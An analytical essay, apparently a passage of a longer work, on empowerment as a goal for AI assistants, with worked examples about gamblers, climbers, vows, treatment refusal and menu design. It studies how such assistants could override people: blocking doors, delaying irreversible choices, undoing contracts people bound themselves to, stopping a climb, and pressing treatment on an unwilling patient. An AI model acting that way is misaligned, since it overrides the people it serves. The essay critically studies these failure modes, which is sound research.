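The argument about the horizon is partly right, as the eight rooms show. Suppose the door opens again after ten steps and the person can then step into any room. With a longer horizon, the assistant counts those later choices while the door is still closed. If the hall again scores 3 bits throughout, as if nobody would interfere, the threshold changes as follows:

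| Horizon | Steps in the closed room that score 0 | Assistant blocks if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | 1/30 |
| 5 steps | 6 | 1/18 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 1/3 |
| 11 steps or more | 0 | no value |

Goal-attainment power gives a similar result without a fixed cut-off. Suppose each room is one goal and the person makes no mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hall scores 2.97 bits. A room that has just closed and will stay closed for ten steps scores 2.72 bits, because the person can still reach the other seven rooms later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hall scores 2.70 bits and the closed room only 0.76.

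If the door never reopens, a more patient assistant is more likely to block. An assistant that discounts by 10 percent per step counts the equivalent of ten steps, so the person's loss totals 30 bits and the threshold is again 1/30. At 1 percent per step, the loss is 300 bits and the threshold falls to 1/300. A longer horizon makes the assistant more tolerant of temporary restrictions but less tolerant of permanent ones, such as becoming a parent.

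The lander with limited fuel has the same problem. Suppose it can reach eight sites, each giving the pilot access to 16 further outcomes that the other sites don't offer. With a long enough horizon, the pilot has 128 possible outcomes (7 bits) in the air and 16 (4 bits) after landing. The fuel limit forces a landing eventually, but the score is highest if the pilot stays up as long as the fuel lasts. Without a reward for the flags, the assistant also has no reason to prefer the pilot's chosen site to the other seven. If roads connected the sites, landing early would barely lower the score, because the pilot could still reach the rest. So the reply works for choices that people can reverse. For irreversible ones, the assistant would delay until the last possible moment instead of refusing, and a couple who want a child soon would have good reason to object.

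The reader in the discussion saw a similar difficulty with money. An assistant with a short cut-off would be short-sighted, while one with a long cut-off would never let people spend their savings. The essay's author answered that most spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends, for example, strengthens a person's social ties. But the author accepted that some spending, such as on an expensive meal eaten alone at home, does reduce empowerment, and that empowerment stands in for only the long-term part of what people want.

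*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* cites as evidence the grid experiment in which a longer horizon stopped the assistant from blocking the path. But on the same grid, a longer horizon made the older program of Du and colleagues start blocking it. The essay also limits its own argument by stating that this kind of assistant does what the person would want if they were selfish or sufficiently long-termist. People who are ready to give up options for something they want now are not sufficiently long-termist, and lengthening the assistant's horizon moves it further from what they want.

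## Would it let people bind themselves?

A couple who have a child lose options as a side effect, but people make some other choices in order to lose an option. Gamblers ask casinos to turn them away, savers put money where they can't reach it, and business partners sign contracts they can't walk away from. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) describes "Christmas saving", which banks offered to people who were poor at saving. Customers committed to weekly deposits until a date in November.

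The podcast Freakonomics described a service that lets people who want to quit smoking or finish a novel set their own penalty for failing, such as a donation to an organisation they hate. The economist Steve Levitt gave weight-loss surgery as another example, calling it one of the ultimate commitment devices. These cases show that some people want fewer options, but they don't show how common this is.

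### Why removing an action never raises channel capacity

Suppose a person can choose from a set of actions A, and a restriction leaves only a smaller set B. Then

max over p(a) on B of MI(A; S′) ≤ max over p(a) on A of MI(A; S′)

Before the restriction, the person could already choose among the remaining actions in any way, by giving the other actions a probability of zero. The restriction can therefore lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

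A gambler who can spend the evening at home, at the cinema, with a friend or at a casino has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. If the casino turns the gambler away, three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits, even if a night at the casino always costs the gambler all their savings. A longer horizon would take the lost savings into account, but empowerment is a maximum that already covers every plan in which the gambler stays away from the casino. Those are the only plans left after exclusion, so exclusion cannot raise empowerment.

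An assistant that maximized channel capacity might still offer the gambler a self-exclusion form. Signing is an extra action, and if being excluded counts as a distinct outcome, the form adds to the outcomes the gambler can bring about. But once the gambler has signed, the assistant can raise the score from 1.58 bits back to 2 by getting the casino to lift the ban.

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song made sailors steer onto the rocks. He plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, and when he struggled to get free, the ropes held. A crew member who maximized Ulysses's channel capacity would have untied him. Even with a horizon long enough to include the shipwreck, the crew member would still have done so, because an untied Ulysses could also have chosen to sail past the rocks.

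This result concerns one person in a fixed environment, scored at a single moment. Most reasons people have for binding themselves depend on something outside those conditions.

### Guarding against one's own lapses

Economists who study temptation have a formula for what a person gains by removing an option:

value of a set of options = max over x of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y of v(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x would be if the person could commit to it in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The last term is the strongest temptation available. Suppose an evening at the cinema has u = 10 and v = 0, while the casino has u = 0 and v = 6. With both available, the person goes to the cinema, but resisting the casino reduces the evening's value by 6, to 4. If the casino has v = 12 instead, the person gambles and the evening is worth 0. Without the casino, the evening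 is worth 10.

In this model, an option can harm a person who never takes it. None of the four empowerment measures has a term for the effort of resisting, so they can register a temptation only when people give in to it or are likely to.

People can bind themselves if the assistant adds up their empowerment over time. Suppose it measures the gambler's empowerment at the start of each of ten evenings, looking one evening ahead. The gambler visits the casino with a fixed probability on any evening they can afford it, and is otherwise equally likely to choose each of the other three places. After one night at the casino, they can only afford to stay at home, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

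| Chance of gambling each evening | Total channel capacity | Total effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 bits | 15.8 bits |
| 5% | 16.1 bits | 14.4 bits |
| 10% | 13.0 bits | 12.3 bits |
| 20% | 8.9 bits | 8.9 bits |
| Casino closed to the gambler | 15.8 bits | 15.8 bits |

Exclusion now raises the total capacity if the chance of gambling exceeds about 5.3 percent an evening. For effective empowerment the threshold is about 0.6 percent, because closing an option that the gambler rarely uses reduces effective empowerment only slightly. The single-moment result still holds on each evening, but the assistant now predicts where the gambler will actually end up instead of assuming the best available plan.

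Exclusion can raise a gambler's goal-attainment power within a single evening, even if gambling does no later harm. Suppose each of the four places is one goal, and a gambler who sets out for any of the other three ends up at the casino with probability ε. With ζ = 2 and no discount, the sum over goals is 3(1 − ε)² + 1 with the casino open and 3 with it closed. Exclusion therefore raises the gambler's power when ε exceeds about 18 percent.

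The 1 in that sum comes from the goal of spending the evening at the casino, which counts as much as any other goal even though the gambler has sworn it off. That equal weighting can reverse the result. Suppose the only possible goals are to go ten evenings without gambling and to gamble at least once. At a lapse rate of 10 percent, someone trying to hold out succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the sum is 0.35² + 1 = 1.12 and the power is 0.17 bits. Exclusion makes the first goal certain and the second impossible, so the sum falls to 1 and the power to 0 bits. An assistant that gives every possible goal the same weight can't favor a resolution over the urge to break it.

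### The exchange about addiction

In a discussion on LessWrong, one person pointed out that people put up many restrictions for their own protection, such as fences at the top of stairs and limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, replied that these restrictions give up some empowerment to gain more. Death, disability and addiction are extremely disempowering, so people can increase their long-term empowerment by committing in advance to limit their access to an addictive drug.

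The critic answered that this reasoning needs a model of human irrationality. Perfectly rational people would avoid simple mistakes without a fence, so a restriction could only take something away from them. The critic argued that modelling irrationality is an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning AI. Cannell disagreed, saying that it is generally a mistake to model irrationality. A child may not understand what the fence is for, but the AI should calculate the child's empowerment using its own, better model of the world, which predicts the fall.

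The ten evenings support part of Cannell's answer. The calculation needed only the probability that the gambler would go to the casino, which an assistant could estimate from past behaviour without a theory of why people gamble. But knowing more about stairs than a child does doesn't by itself justify a fence, because the child could keep away from the edge. The assistant also has to predict that the child won't, and channel capacity at a single moment leaves out such predictions about behaviour.

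Prediction alone would also justify keeping out people who want to gamble. The table gives the same totals for a gambler who begs to be kept out and for one who enjoys the casino and accepts the losses, so an assistant that relied on these totals would exclude both or neither. To treat them differently, it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The critic's objection is hard to answer here, because the same record of visits fits someone who wants to gamble and someone who wants to stop and keeps failing. A mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone can't determine which split between goals and mistakes is correct, and that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't remove the ambiguity.

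In practice, an assistant could use a signed form to tell the two gamblers apart. But it would then be using evidence about what a particular person wants, and would no longer be goal-agnostic. It would also need a rule for what to do when someone who signed the form later asks to enter the casino. Heitzig and Potham allow for goals that change, so their assistant could treat the visit as a lapse, in which case the casino threatens the person's power, or as the pursuit of a new goal, in which case refusing entry does.

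### Earning other people's trust

People also bind themselves to change what others do. Suppose a lender will finance any one of eight machines, but only if the borrower can't run off with the money. Without a binding contract there is no loan, and the borrower has 0 bits of influence over which machine to run. With the contract, the borrower can choose any of the eight, which is 3 bits. Giving up an action raises the score here because it changes the borrower's environment, which includes the lender. If the lender would lend regardless, the freedom to run off would double the number of outcomes, and the contract would cut the borrower's influence from 4 bits to 3.

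So even channel capacity can favour a contract if the assistant's model includes the lender's reaction. Effective empowerment could also capture this benefit through records of who received loans and what they did with them. Under goal-attainment power, the borrower would go from having no attainable goals to having eight.

Once the borrower has the money, though, the assistant has an incentive to help them escape the contract, because doing so would raise their capacity from 3 bits to 4. A lender who knew that the borrower had such an assistant would have good reason to refuse the loan. The lender can trust the contract only if the assistant can't undo it, or if the assistant's score gives enough weight to the loans the borrower would lose later.

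### Commitments valued for themselves

Some people marry or take religious vows because they want to be bound, even though they neither fear a lapse nor hope to influence anyone. A promise that either side could drop without consequence would be a different promise, and they would consider it worse.

Closing the exit lowers channel capacity. It doesn't change effective empowerment if the person would never have used the exit, so an assistant that maximized effective empowerment would have no reason to help with the vow or prevent it. Goal-attainment power can do better, because being bound by the vow can itself be one of the goals.

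Suppose the possible goals are to stay together, to separate, and to be bound by a vow. Before the couple decide, all three are within reach, so the score with no discount is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. After the vow, the first and third are certain and the second is impossible, so the score is 1 bit. If the designer had left the vow out of the list, the score would have fallen from 1 bit to 0. Including the vow gives the assistant a reason to make vows possible, since blocking them would put one goal permanently out of reach. But the score still falls when the couple take the vow, so an assistant that gives weight to their later power still has a reason to delay it.

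### When the assistant binds itself

An assistant can make commitments too, and Heitzig and Potham prove that theirs would under certain assumptions. They assume a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and whose possible goals don't depend on whether the assistant commits. They also assume that the assistant always picks the highest-scoring action and that, before anything else happens, it can bind itself to a pure policy, meaning a fixed response to every situation. The assistant then does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway.

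The gain comes entirely from what the person believes. Suppose someone wants a parcel to reach one of two addresses. The assistant would always deliver it, but the person thinks it does so only 60 percent of the time. Carrying the parcel on foot works 80 percent of the time, so the person walks. The parcel can then reach either address with probability 0.8, and goal-attainment power is log₂ (2 × 0.8²) = 0.36 bits, with no discount. If the assistant binds itself to deliver, the person hands the parcel over, delivery to either address becomes certain, and the power is 1 bit. If the person had already believed the assistant was 90 percent reliable, the commitment would have changed nothing, because they would have handed the parcel over anyway.

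Channel capacity is 1 bit with or without the commitment, because the person could have handed over the parcel all along. Heitzig and Potham therefore argue that an assistant maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to commit, since it doesn't model what people believe.

The proof holds only under narrow assumptions. It requires a person who makes no mistakes and an assistant that maximizes fully, although elsewhere Heitzig and Potham stress that people make mistakes and recommend soft maximization. The commitment must also be binding, and the person must be able to observe it. Finally, the proof excludes goals that depend on the commitment itself, and that dependence is what matters most in a vow.

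The assistant's commitment also differs in purpose from Ulysses's. Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected to want something else once he heard the song. The assistant in the proof promises only what it would have done anyway. Keeping the gambler out of the casino, or the borrower to the contract, may require the assistant to act against its own later score, and the proof doesn't show that it would bind itself to do that.

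## Would it put control and survival above wellbeing?

Several supporters of empowerment hoped it would prevent overprotection. Du and colleagues present it as a way to avoid an assistant that is overly helpful but constricting. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed it as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, with aims that included protecting the human partner.

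The hope has some basis. An assistant that only minimized harm would do best to lock a person in a padded room. One that maximized empowerment would gain nothing by this, because a person locked in the room has 0 bits of empowerment, the same as a dead person. But a dead person stays at 0 bits permanently, so anything that might kill someone puts all their future empowerment at risk. An assistant that adds up empowerment over time has to count that loss.

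### The price of a climb

Suppose a person has 10 bits of empowerment at every step, or 1,024 different outcomes to choose from. With a discount factor of 0.999, their discounted future empowerment totals 10 / (1 − 0.999) = 10,000 bits. A climb with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death reduces that total by 10 bits on average. To make up for this, a one-step climb would have to add 10 bits during that step, multiplying the person's options about a thousandfold. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 1,000 bits, the average loss is 1 bit, and doubling the person's options is enough.

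| Risk of death | Options must grow by a factor of (discount 0.99) | Options must grow by a factor of (discount 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0007 | 1.007 |

Small risks reduce a person's expected power only slightly, but a climber on a rock face usually has fewer options than someone on the ground. A system that maximizes empowerment doesn't count the pleasure of climbing. If the climb brings no later gain in power, the system would rate it below staying on the ground, at any level of risk and any discount on future power.

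The assistant would accept risk more readily for a lasting gain. An operation with the same 1-in-1,000 risk breaks even if it adds 0.01 bits at every later step, which is 0.7 percent more options. The discount makes no difference here, because the gain and the possible loss extend over the same future. The assistant could therefore favour an operation that slightly improves someone's mobility but oppose a climb they have looked forward to for years.

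Preventing the climb closes one of the person's 1,024 options, which lowers their power by 0.0014 bits per step, or 1.4 bits over their whole future at a discount of 0.999. Allowing a single climb lowers it by 10 bits, so a lifelong ban on climbing preserves more power. The assistant would also close half of the person's options for good if this removed a risk of death of more than about 1 in 9,000 per step.

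All these figures assume the assistant predicts that the person will actually climb. As with the gambler and the casino, channel capacity at a single moment gives the assistant no reason to remove the option.

An assistant could also prevent the climb by refusing to supply a rope. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to weigh the power that a dangerous tool gives someone now against the power they might lose later. It would hand over the tool only if it believed that the person would most probably not come to harm, and it would be even stricter about tools for harming others.

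### Rules that penalize low power

Heitzig and Potham don't simply add up bits. Their main worry is disempowerment, so their rule gives extra weight to times when people have little power. For one person, with the rule's adjustable parameters set to 1, it becomes

L = −log₂ (expected value of Σₜ γᵗ 2^(−Iₜ))

where Iₜ is the person's power at step t. Each step adds a penalty of 2^(−I), which is 1 at 0 bits, 0.5 at 1 bit and about 0.001 at 10 bits. If a dead person counts as having 0 bits, the lowest value this measure allows, a step after death weighs about a thousand times as much as a step alive.

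A 1-in-1,000 risk of death now roughly doubles the expected penalty at every later step, which is as bad as permanently losing 1 bit. Under plain addition, the same risk was only as bad as permanently losing 0.01 bits.

Extra power during the climb can no longer make up for the risk. It removes at most that step's penalty of 0.001, while the risk adds about 1 to the total at a discount of 0.999. Even unlimited power for one step would justify only a risk of about one in a million, or one in 100,000 at a discount of 0.99. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their rule's strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

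The rule protects life only if the assistant keeps counting people after they die. A person with unlimited power adds no penalty, and neither does a person who isn't counted, so if the assistant dropped people from its list when they died, it would score each death as if that person had become all-powerful.

### Refusing treatment

Stephen Zhao, who raised the hovering copilot as an objection to Jacob Cannell's essay, thought the conflict was clearest for people who do not want to go on living. He said it would be a nightmare if an assistant kept someone alive against their will while they felt steadily worse, and noted that several countries allow euthanasia. He also mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

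Refusing medical treatment is a more common case. In many countries, a competent adult may decline treatment even if they will die without it. Suppose a seriously ill patient can either have treatment and live for 100 more steps in hospital, with 2 bits of empowerment per step, or go home and live for 20 steps, with 4 bits per step. If future steps are not discounted, treatment is worth 200 bits and going home is worth 80. The assistant would press for treatment, even though the patient wants to spend their remaining time with family.

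If the treatment left the patient so weak that they had only 0.5 bits per step, the treatment would be worth 50 bits and the assistant would support going home. The assistant would then agree with the patient, but it would be judging only by how much the patient could still do, so pain would count only where it limited that.

In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell conceded that an AI which optimized only for a person's empowerment would never want them to give up. Cannell saw this as an advantage, arguing that any fully successful alignment method would also prevent people from ending their lives. Cannell's main argument used the case of Bob, a contented man until a chance event gives him a benign brain tumour that makes him want to die. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to step in, and even with it he would probably accept a cure if there were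 one. Cannell added that most people prefer others to go on living, and that this preference would prevail if everyone's considered wishes were combined.

The example of Bob is persuasive because a curable illness has changed his judgement. It hardly applies to a patient who has thought for months about an incurable illness. Cannell's argument relies on people choosing relief from suffering over death when both are possible, but this patient can't choose relief. Deferring to what most people prefer would also let strangers override the patient's decision about their own body.

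Another participant pointed out that the problem wouldn't be limited to death. An AI that resists a person's power falling to zero would also resist any smaller loss, so people would have to negotiate with it or overpower it to get things they might reasonably want.

### Is control what people want?

A more general objection in the same discussion was that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. An AI with an empowerment objective would therefore pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves.

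Suppose a painkiller makes someone drowsy and halves the number of things they can do in an evening. This reduces their empowerment by 1 bit, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would advise against the drug if the person could still do all those things while in pain, however bad the pain was. If the pain prevented them from doing three quarters of those things, relieving it would add 2 bits, more than the drug takes away, and the assistant would approve.

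Cannell argues that the two aims rarely diverge. On this view, the drives for power, knowledge, social status, curiosity and even fun all derive from empowerment, because evolution favoured animals that kept their options open. Video games, for example, are fun because they give players an exaggerated sense of growing control. The chief exception is sexual attraction, along with the related mechanisms of love and altruism. Cannell also argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as humanity does, so an AI that fixed them in place could do great damage.

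The critic was willing to accept that evolution gave people a taste for fun because it tended to increase their power. But people don't pursue fun as a means to power, and the origin of a desire doesn't determine what would satisfy it. Another participant argued similarly that music contains patterns a computer can compress, but an AI that searched for the most compressible sounds wouldn't produce good music. Likewise, friendship may give people more influence than loneliness, but an AI that searched for the greatest influence might not arrive at friendship.

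The claim about stability is also weak, because the likelihood that some values will change is a reason not to fix them permanently, but doesn't justify giving them no weight. The critic added that these values determine whether the future is worth having, so people care about how they change. Cannell accepted part of the objection and proposed that an AI use learned human values for short-term wellbeing and empowerment for the long term, though such an AI would no longer be goal-agnostic.

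The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, also values what people are able to do. Sen compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could eat. Empowerment captures this difference, which a measure of nutrition alone would miss. But Sen also cares about what people achieve with their freedom, and Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes health, play and emotional attachment alongside control over one's environment. She argues that more of one capability can't simply make up for the loss of another.

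In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) apply this approach to AI. They describe paternalism as unjustified when someone replaces a person's set of options with one they consider best for that person, without adequately justifying the change. They warn that this can happen when a designer builds an AI product to help people without understanding the goals and values that define a good life for them. A goal-agnostic assistant lacks that understanding. A higher score alone wouldn't justify taking away the climb, because the score doesn't include what climbing means to the climber.

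Heitzig and Potham also drew on Sen, but they deliberately leave such values out. They object that London and Heidari's approach would require an AI to have a deep understanding of meaning, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. In their own measure, being free of pain is one goal among many.

### Does feeling in control make people happier?

Cannell's position would be stronger if control reliably improved wellbeing. The best-known experiments on this took place in homes for older people. In 1976, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin compared two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, 47 residents heard a talk about how much they could decide for themselves, and each received a plant to look after. On the other floor, 44 residents heard that the staff were responsible for them, and they received plants that the nurses watered.

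Three weeks later, 48 percent of the first group said they felt happier, compared with 25 percent of the second. After 18 months, 15 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second had died. In groups this small, a difference in deaths at least that large would happen by chance about one time in eleven. Each floor also heard only one version of the talk, so other differences between the floors could explain the results.

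In the same year, the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit 40 residents of a retirement home. Residents who chose the visiting times did better than those visited at random or not at all, but no better than those who were only told the times in advance. Knowing what to expect may therefore have helped as much as control did. After the visits ended, both groups that had benefited declined, while the others remained stable.

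These studies suggest that people with very little control over their daily lives can become happier when they get a little more. They don't show that people who already have plenty would benefit from more, or that control should outweigh pain. The Lunar Lander study didn't measure wellbeing.

### Stopping people now for the sake of later freedom

Someone who pulls a child out of the path of a car overrides what the child wants at that moment and preserves decades of choices. An assistant could defend stopping a climber in the same way. John Stuart Mill discussed a case between the two, in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is dangerous and it might still hold, Mill thought the bystander should only warn him.

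The calculation for the climb treats an informed climber and an ignorant one the same if they are equally likely to fall, because they face the same loss. The assistant might warn both, since a warning takes little effort and could change what they do, but it would still stop the informed climber who decided to go.

The appeal to later freedom also fails if that freedom never arrives. With a constant discount, the climber would lose 10 bits whether they climbed today or at any later step, so the assistant would always tell them to wait. Without a discount, the average loss would fall with age, from 10 bits with 1,000 steps left to 1 bit with 100 left. The assistant would therefore be most willing to allow the climb near the end of the person's life, when they might no longer be able to make it.

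Cannell expects advanced AI to extend human lives greatly, perhaps without limit. If people lived ten times as long, the first climber would have 10,000 steps left and would lose 100 bits by making the same climb.

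## What if it misjudges what people can do with their options?

An option is of little use to someone who can't find it, understand it or carry it out. Cannell gives an extreme example in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Some strings of keystrokes would give whoever typed them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and anyone with a keyboard could type one today. A measure that counts every sequence of actions people could physically perform would treat that money as already theirs.

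Someone who doesn't know the secret key to a cryptocurrency account, typically a 256-bit number, has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing it at random. Channel capacity doesn't reflect how unlikely a correct guess is, because typing the correct key is one of the actions open to the person.

The same flaw affects more ordinary kinds of help. If someone has forgotten the password to their savings account, reminding them doesn't change which keystrokes open it. The reminder adds nothing to their channel capacity, so an assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to give it, or to explain a form or translate a sign. The reminder does increase their goal-attainment power, because their chance of reaching the money rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

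Cannell proposes counting only the states that an agent could feasibly reach, and modeling its actions as the output of a mind with limited computing power. He also expects the rough estimates that programs use in practice to reduce the problem. Sampling would remove the imaginary billions, since none of 1,000 random strings would open the account. But for the same reason, it would miss the rightful owner's ability to open the account, even if the owner had memorized the key.

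Cannell thinks such misjudgments matter little for safety, because any powerful AI will have to solve the same problem to model its own actions. However, an AI that overestimates itself can learn from failing at its own tasks, while it may never find out that a person it overestimated has failed. Cannell also expects an AI to use its model of itself as a template for other minds until it has enough evidence about each individual. An AI that can compare thousands of options in a second would then start by overestimating almost everyone.

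### How long should a menu be?

Heitzig and Potham work out how many options an assistant should offer if it takes human error into account. The assistant chooses the number of items on a menu, k. Each item leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is one possible goal. The person has one item in mind but may pick another by mistake, and the chance of picking the intended one is

C = eᵇ / (eᵇ + k − 1)

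where b is the person's reliability. The quantity eᵇ is how many times likelier the person is to pick the intended item than any particular other item. For b = 3 it is about 20, which gives a 95 percent chance of success with two items, 69 percent with ten and 17 percent with 100.

Adding up the k goals and taking the logarithm, as goal-attainment power requires, gives

I = log₂ (k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ eᵇ − ζ log₂ (eᵇ + k − 1)

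A longer menu increases the first term but also increases the last, which counts against the person. Power is highest where one more item changes both by the same amount, which happens when 1/k = ζ / (eᵇ + k − 1). Solving for k gives the best length:

k = (eᵇ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and b = 3, the best menu has about 19 items and gives the person 2.4 bits. A menu of 100 items gives only 1.5 bits, although its channel capacity is 6.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham conclude that a robot maximizing channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, while theirs would stop adding options before it overwhelmed people.

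Effective empowerment sets no such limit here, because it measures the effect of what people do, whether or not they meant to. Someone overwhelmed by 100 items who picks one at random still scores 6.6 bits, because each pick determines the outcome.

Even when the 19-item menu includes the item people want, they get it only 53 percent of the time. For anyone with a reliability of about 3 or more, the chance of success at the best menu length is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, or one half when ζ = 2. That may be acceptable for choosing a film but not a medicine, and the formula treats all wrong picks as equally bad.

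A short menu may also leave out what the person wants. If someone is equally likely to want any of 100 things, an arbitrary selection of 19 includes the right one 19 percent of the time. The person then picks it 53 percent of the time, so they get what they want in 10 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when all 100 items are on the menu. The shorter menu scores higher only because ζ = 2 favors reliability, giving 19 goals at 53 percent each a higher total than 100 goals at 17 percent. To raise the person's success rate with a short menu, the assistant would need to infer which items they are likely to want.

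The assistant could instead keep all 100 items and sort them into ten groups of ten. The person then makes two easier choices, each with a 69 percent chance of success. Both choices succeed 48 percent of the time, and power rises to 4.5 bits, three times that of the unsorted list. This estimate ignores the discount for the extra step and assumes that people choose a group as reliably as they choose an item.

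Heitzig and Potham describe a related method for a robot with a fixed number of buttons that each trigger a different behaviour. The robot first sorts the possible goals into one group per button. It then works out the best behaviour for each group, moves every goal to the button that serves it best, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change. But they assume in this example that the person always presses the right button.

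### When the assistant has the wrong person in mind

The best menu length grows exponentially with the person's reliability, b, so modestly misjudging b produces a menu of very different length. The table shows the effect on someone whose true reliability is 3.

| Assistant believes | Items offered | Chance of picking the intended item | Power the assistant expects | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
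| b = 1 | 2 | 95% | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits |
| b = 2 | 6 | 80% | 1.1 bits | 1.9 bits |
| b = 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 2.4 bits |
| b = 4 | 54 | 27% | 3.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| b = 5 | 147 | 12% | 5.2 bits | 1.1 bits |

An assistant that estimates b = 5 overwhelms the person with 147 items, while one that estimates b = 1 patronizes them by offering only two. Either error leaves the person with less than half of the power they could have had.

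Giving people too many options is probably easier to notice than giving them too few, because they keep getting the wrong thing and may complain. With a two-item menu, people successfully pick the item they want 95 percent of the time when it is on the menu. An assistant that measured only this success rate could take it as proof that short menus work. Its records would not show that 17 items were missing.

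An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for every user. If half of an assistant's users are novices with b = 2 and half are experts with b = 4, a menu designed for b = 3 reduces each group's power by about 0.4 bits, from 1.1 to 0.7 for the novices and from 3.8 to 3.4 for the experts.

### Does too much choice overwhelm people?

Psychologists call the harm from having too many options choice overload. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either six or 24 exotic jams for tasting in a shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 30 percent bought a jam when there were six and 3 percent when there were 24. In another of their experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six.

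Later results were much less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The paper reported each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the small and the large selection in standard deviations, with positive values meaning overload. The jam study had a d of 0.77, while a repetition with 504 people in a German supermarket had a d of 0.02. The average over all 63 comparisons was also 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

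An average near zero doesn't mean that the number of options never matters. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so extra options may help in one situation and harm in another. Several experiments in their collection varied the circumstances as well as the number of options:

| Choice | Easier circumstances | d | Harder circumstances | d |
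|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Chooser already has an ideal in mind | −0.36 | No ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute to compare | −0.12 | Six attributes | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Four attributes | −0.28 | Nine attributes | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These samples were small, with 21 people in each of the two time-pressure conditions, so the individual values are rough. But across the whole collection, people with expertise or clear preferences also did better with more options than others did, by about half a standard deviation. The size of the larger selection showed no linear relationship with overload.

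Chernev and colleagues reached a similar view in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), which drew on 99 observations of 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (for example, under time pressure), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure of their own preferences, or when they aren't committed to buying anything.

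Overload may be more common than these averages suggest. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that more people should find something they like in a larger selection. About 12 percent of everyone who walked past the six jams bought one. If whether a shopper liked one jam were independent of whether they liked another, around 40 percent should have bought from the 24. A study that found 12 percent in both cases would report no overload, even though many shoppers had missed a jam they would have liked.

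To show what the usual test can miss, Dean and colleagues paid 1,832 people online to choose between sums of money. A default sum, selected in advance, appeared as a plain number. The other options were additions written in words, which took some effort to work out. When all 12 additions were on the screen, 22 percent of participants kept the default, although two of the additions paid more. When only one or two were shown, an average of 71 percent kept it, so the usual comparison would suggest that more choice was better. But many of these smaller sets contained nothing better than the default. In 15 of the 78 smaller sets, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full set, and five of these differences remained significant after a strict correction for making 78 comparisons. Some people therefore missed a better option in the long list that they would have found in a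 short one.

The results also suggested that overload began with only three options, including the default. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a task likely to cause overload, so their experiment shows that it can happen but not how often.

This evidence supports the general idea behind the menu formula, that the best number of options depends on how reliably a person can choose among them, but it doesn't support any fixed limit, such as 19. The formula also assumes that people always pick something, although shoppers can walk away, and that every item competes equally for attention. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) describes how people may instead narrow down a long list before they have noticed what distinguishes the options. A voter facing 20 candidates might drop the one with the most unusual programme without reading it, and end up considering a narrower range of views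 than with five candidates.

### Whose abilities are easiest to misjudge?

An assistant with little information about a person has to rely on what is typical, so it is most likely to misjudge people who differ from those in its training data. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about assistance for blind and visually impaired people, mainly criticizes designers of AI agents for assuming that the user can see. Hu and colleagues collected 778 examples of tasks from 417 publications. About a third of the tasks involved reading, and another third involved moving around safely. They argue that most agents are built for people who can easily check a result and tolerate some trial and error. A blind pedestrian who hears that a crossing is clear has no quick way to confirm it, and a mistake could be fatal.

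The paper doesn't test empowerment-based assistants, but such an assistant could make the same errors. It might count an option as available when it is behind an unlabelled button that a screen reader (a program that reads text aloud) can't identify. If the assistant measured empowerment by channel capacity, it would have no reason to add the label, because pressing the right spot already opens the option. Long menus also take longer to hear than to see. At two seconds an item, a screen reader takes 38 seconds to read 19 items and almost five minutes to read 147. Goal-attainment power can account for this delay through its discount, but only if the model of the human reflects that the person is listening.

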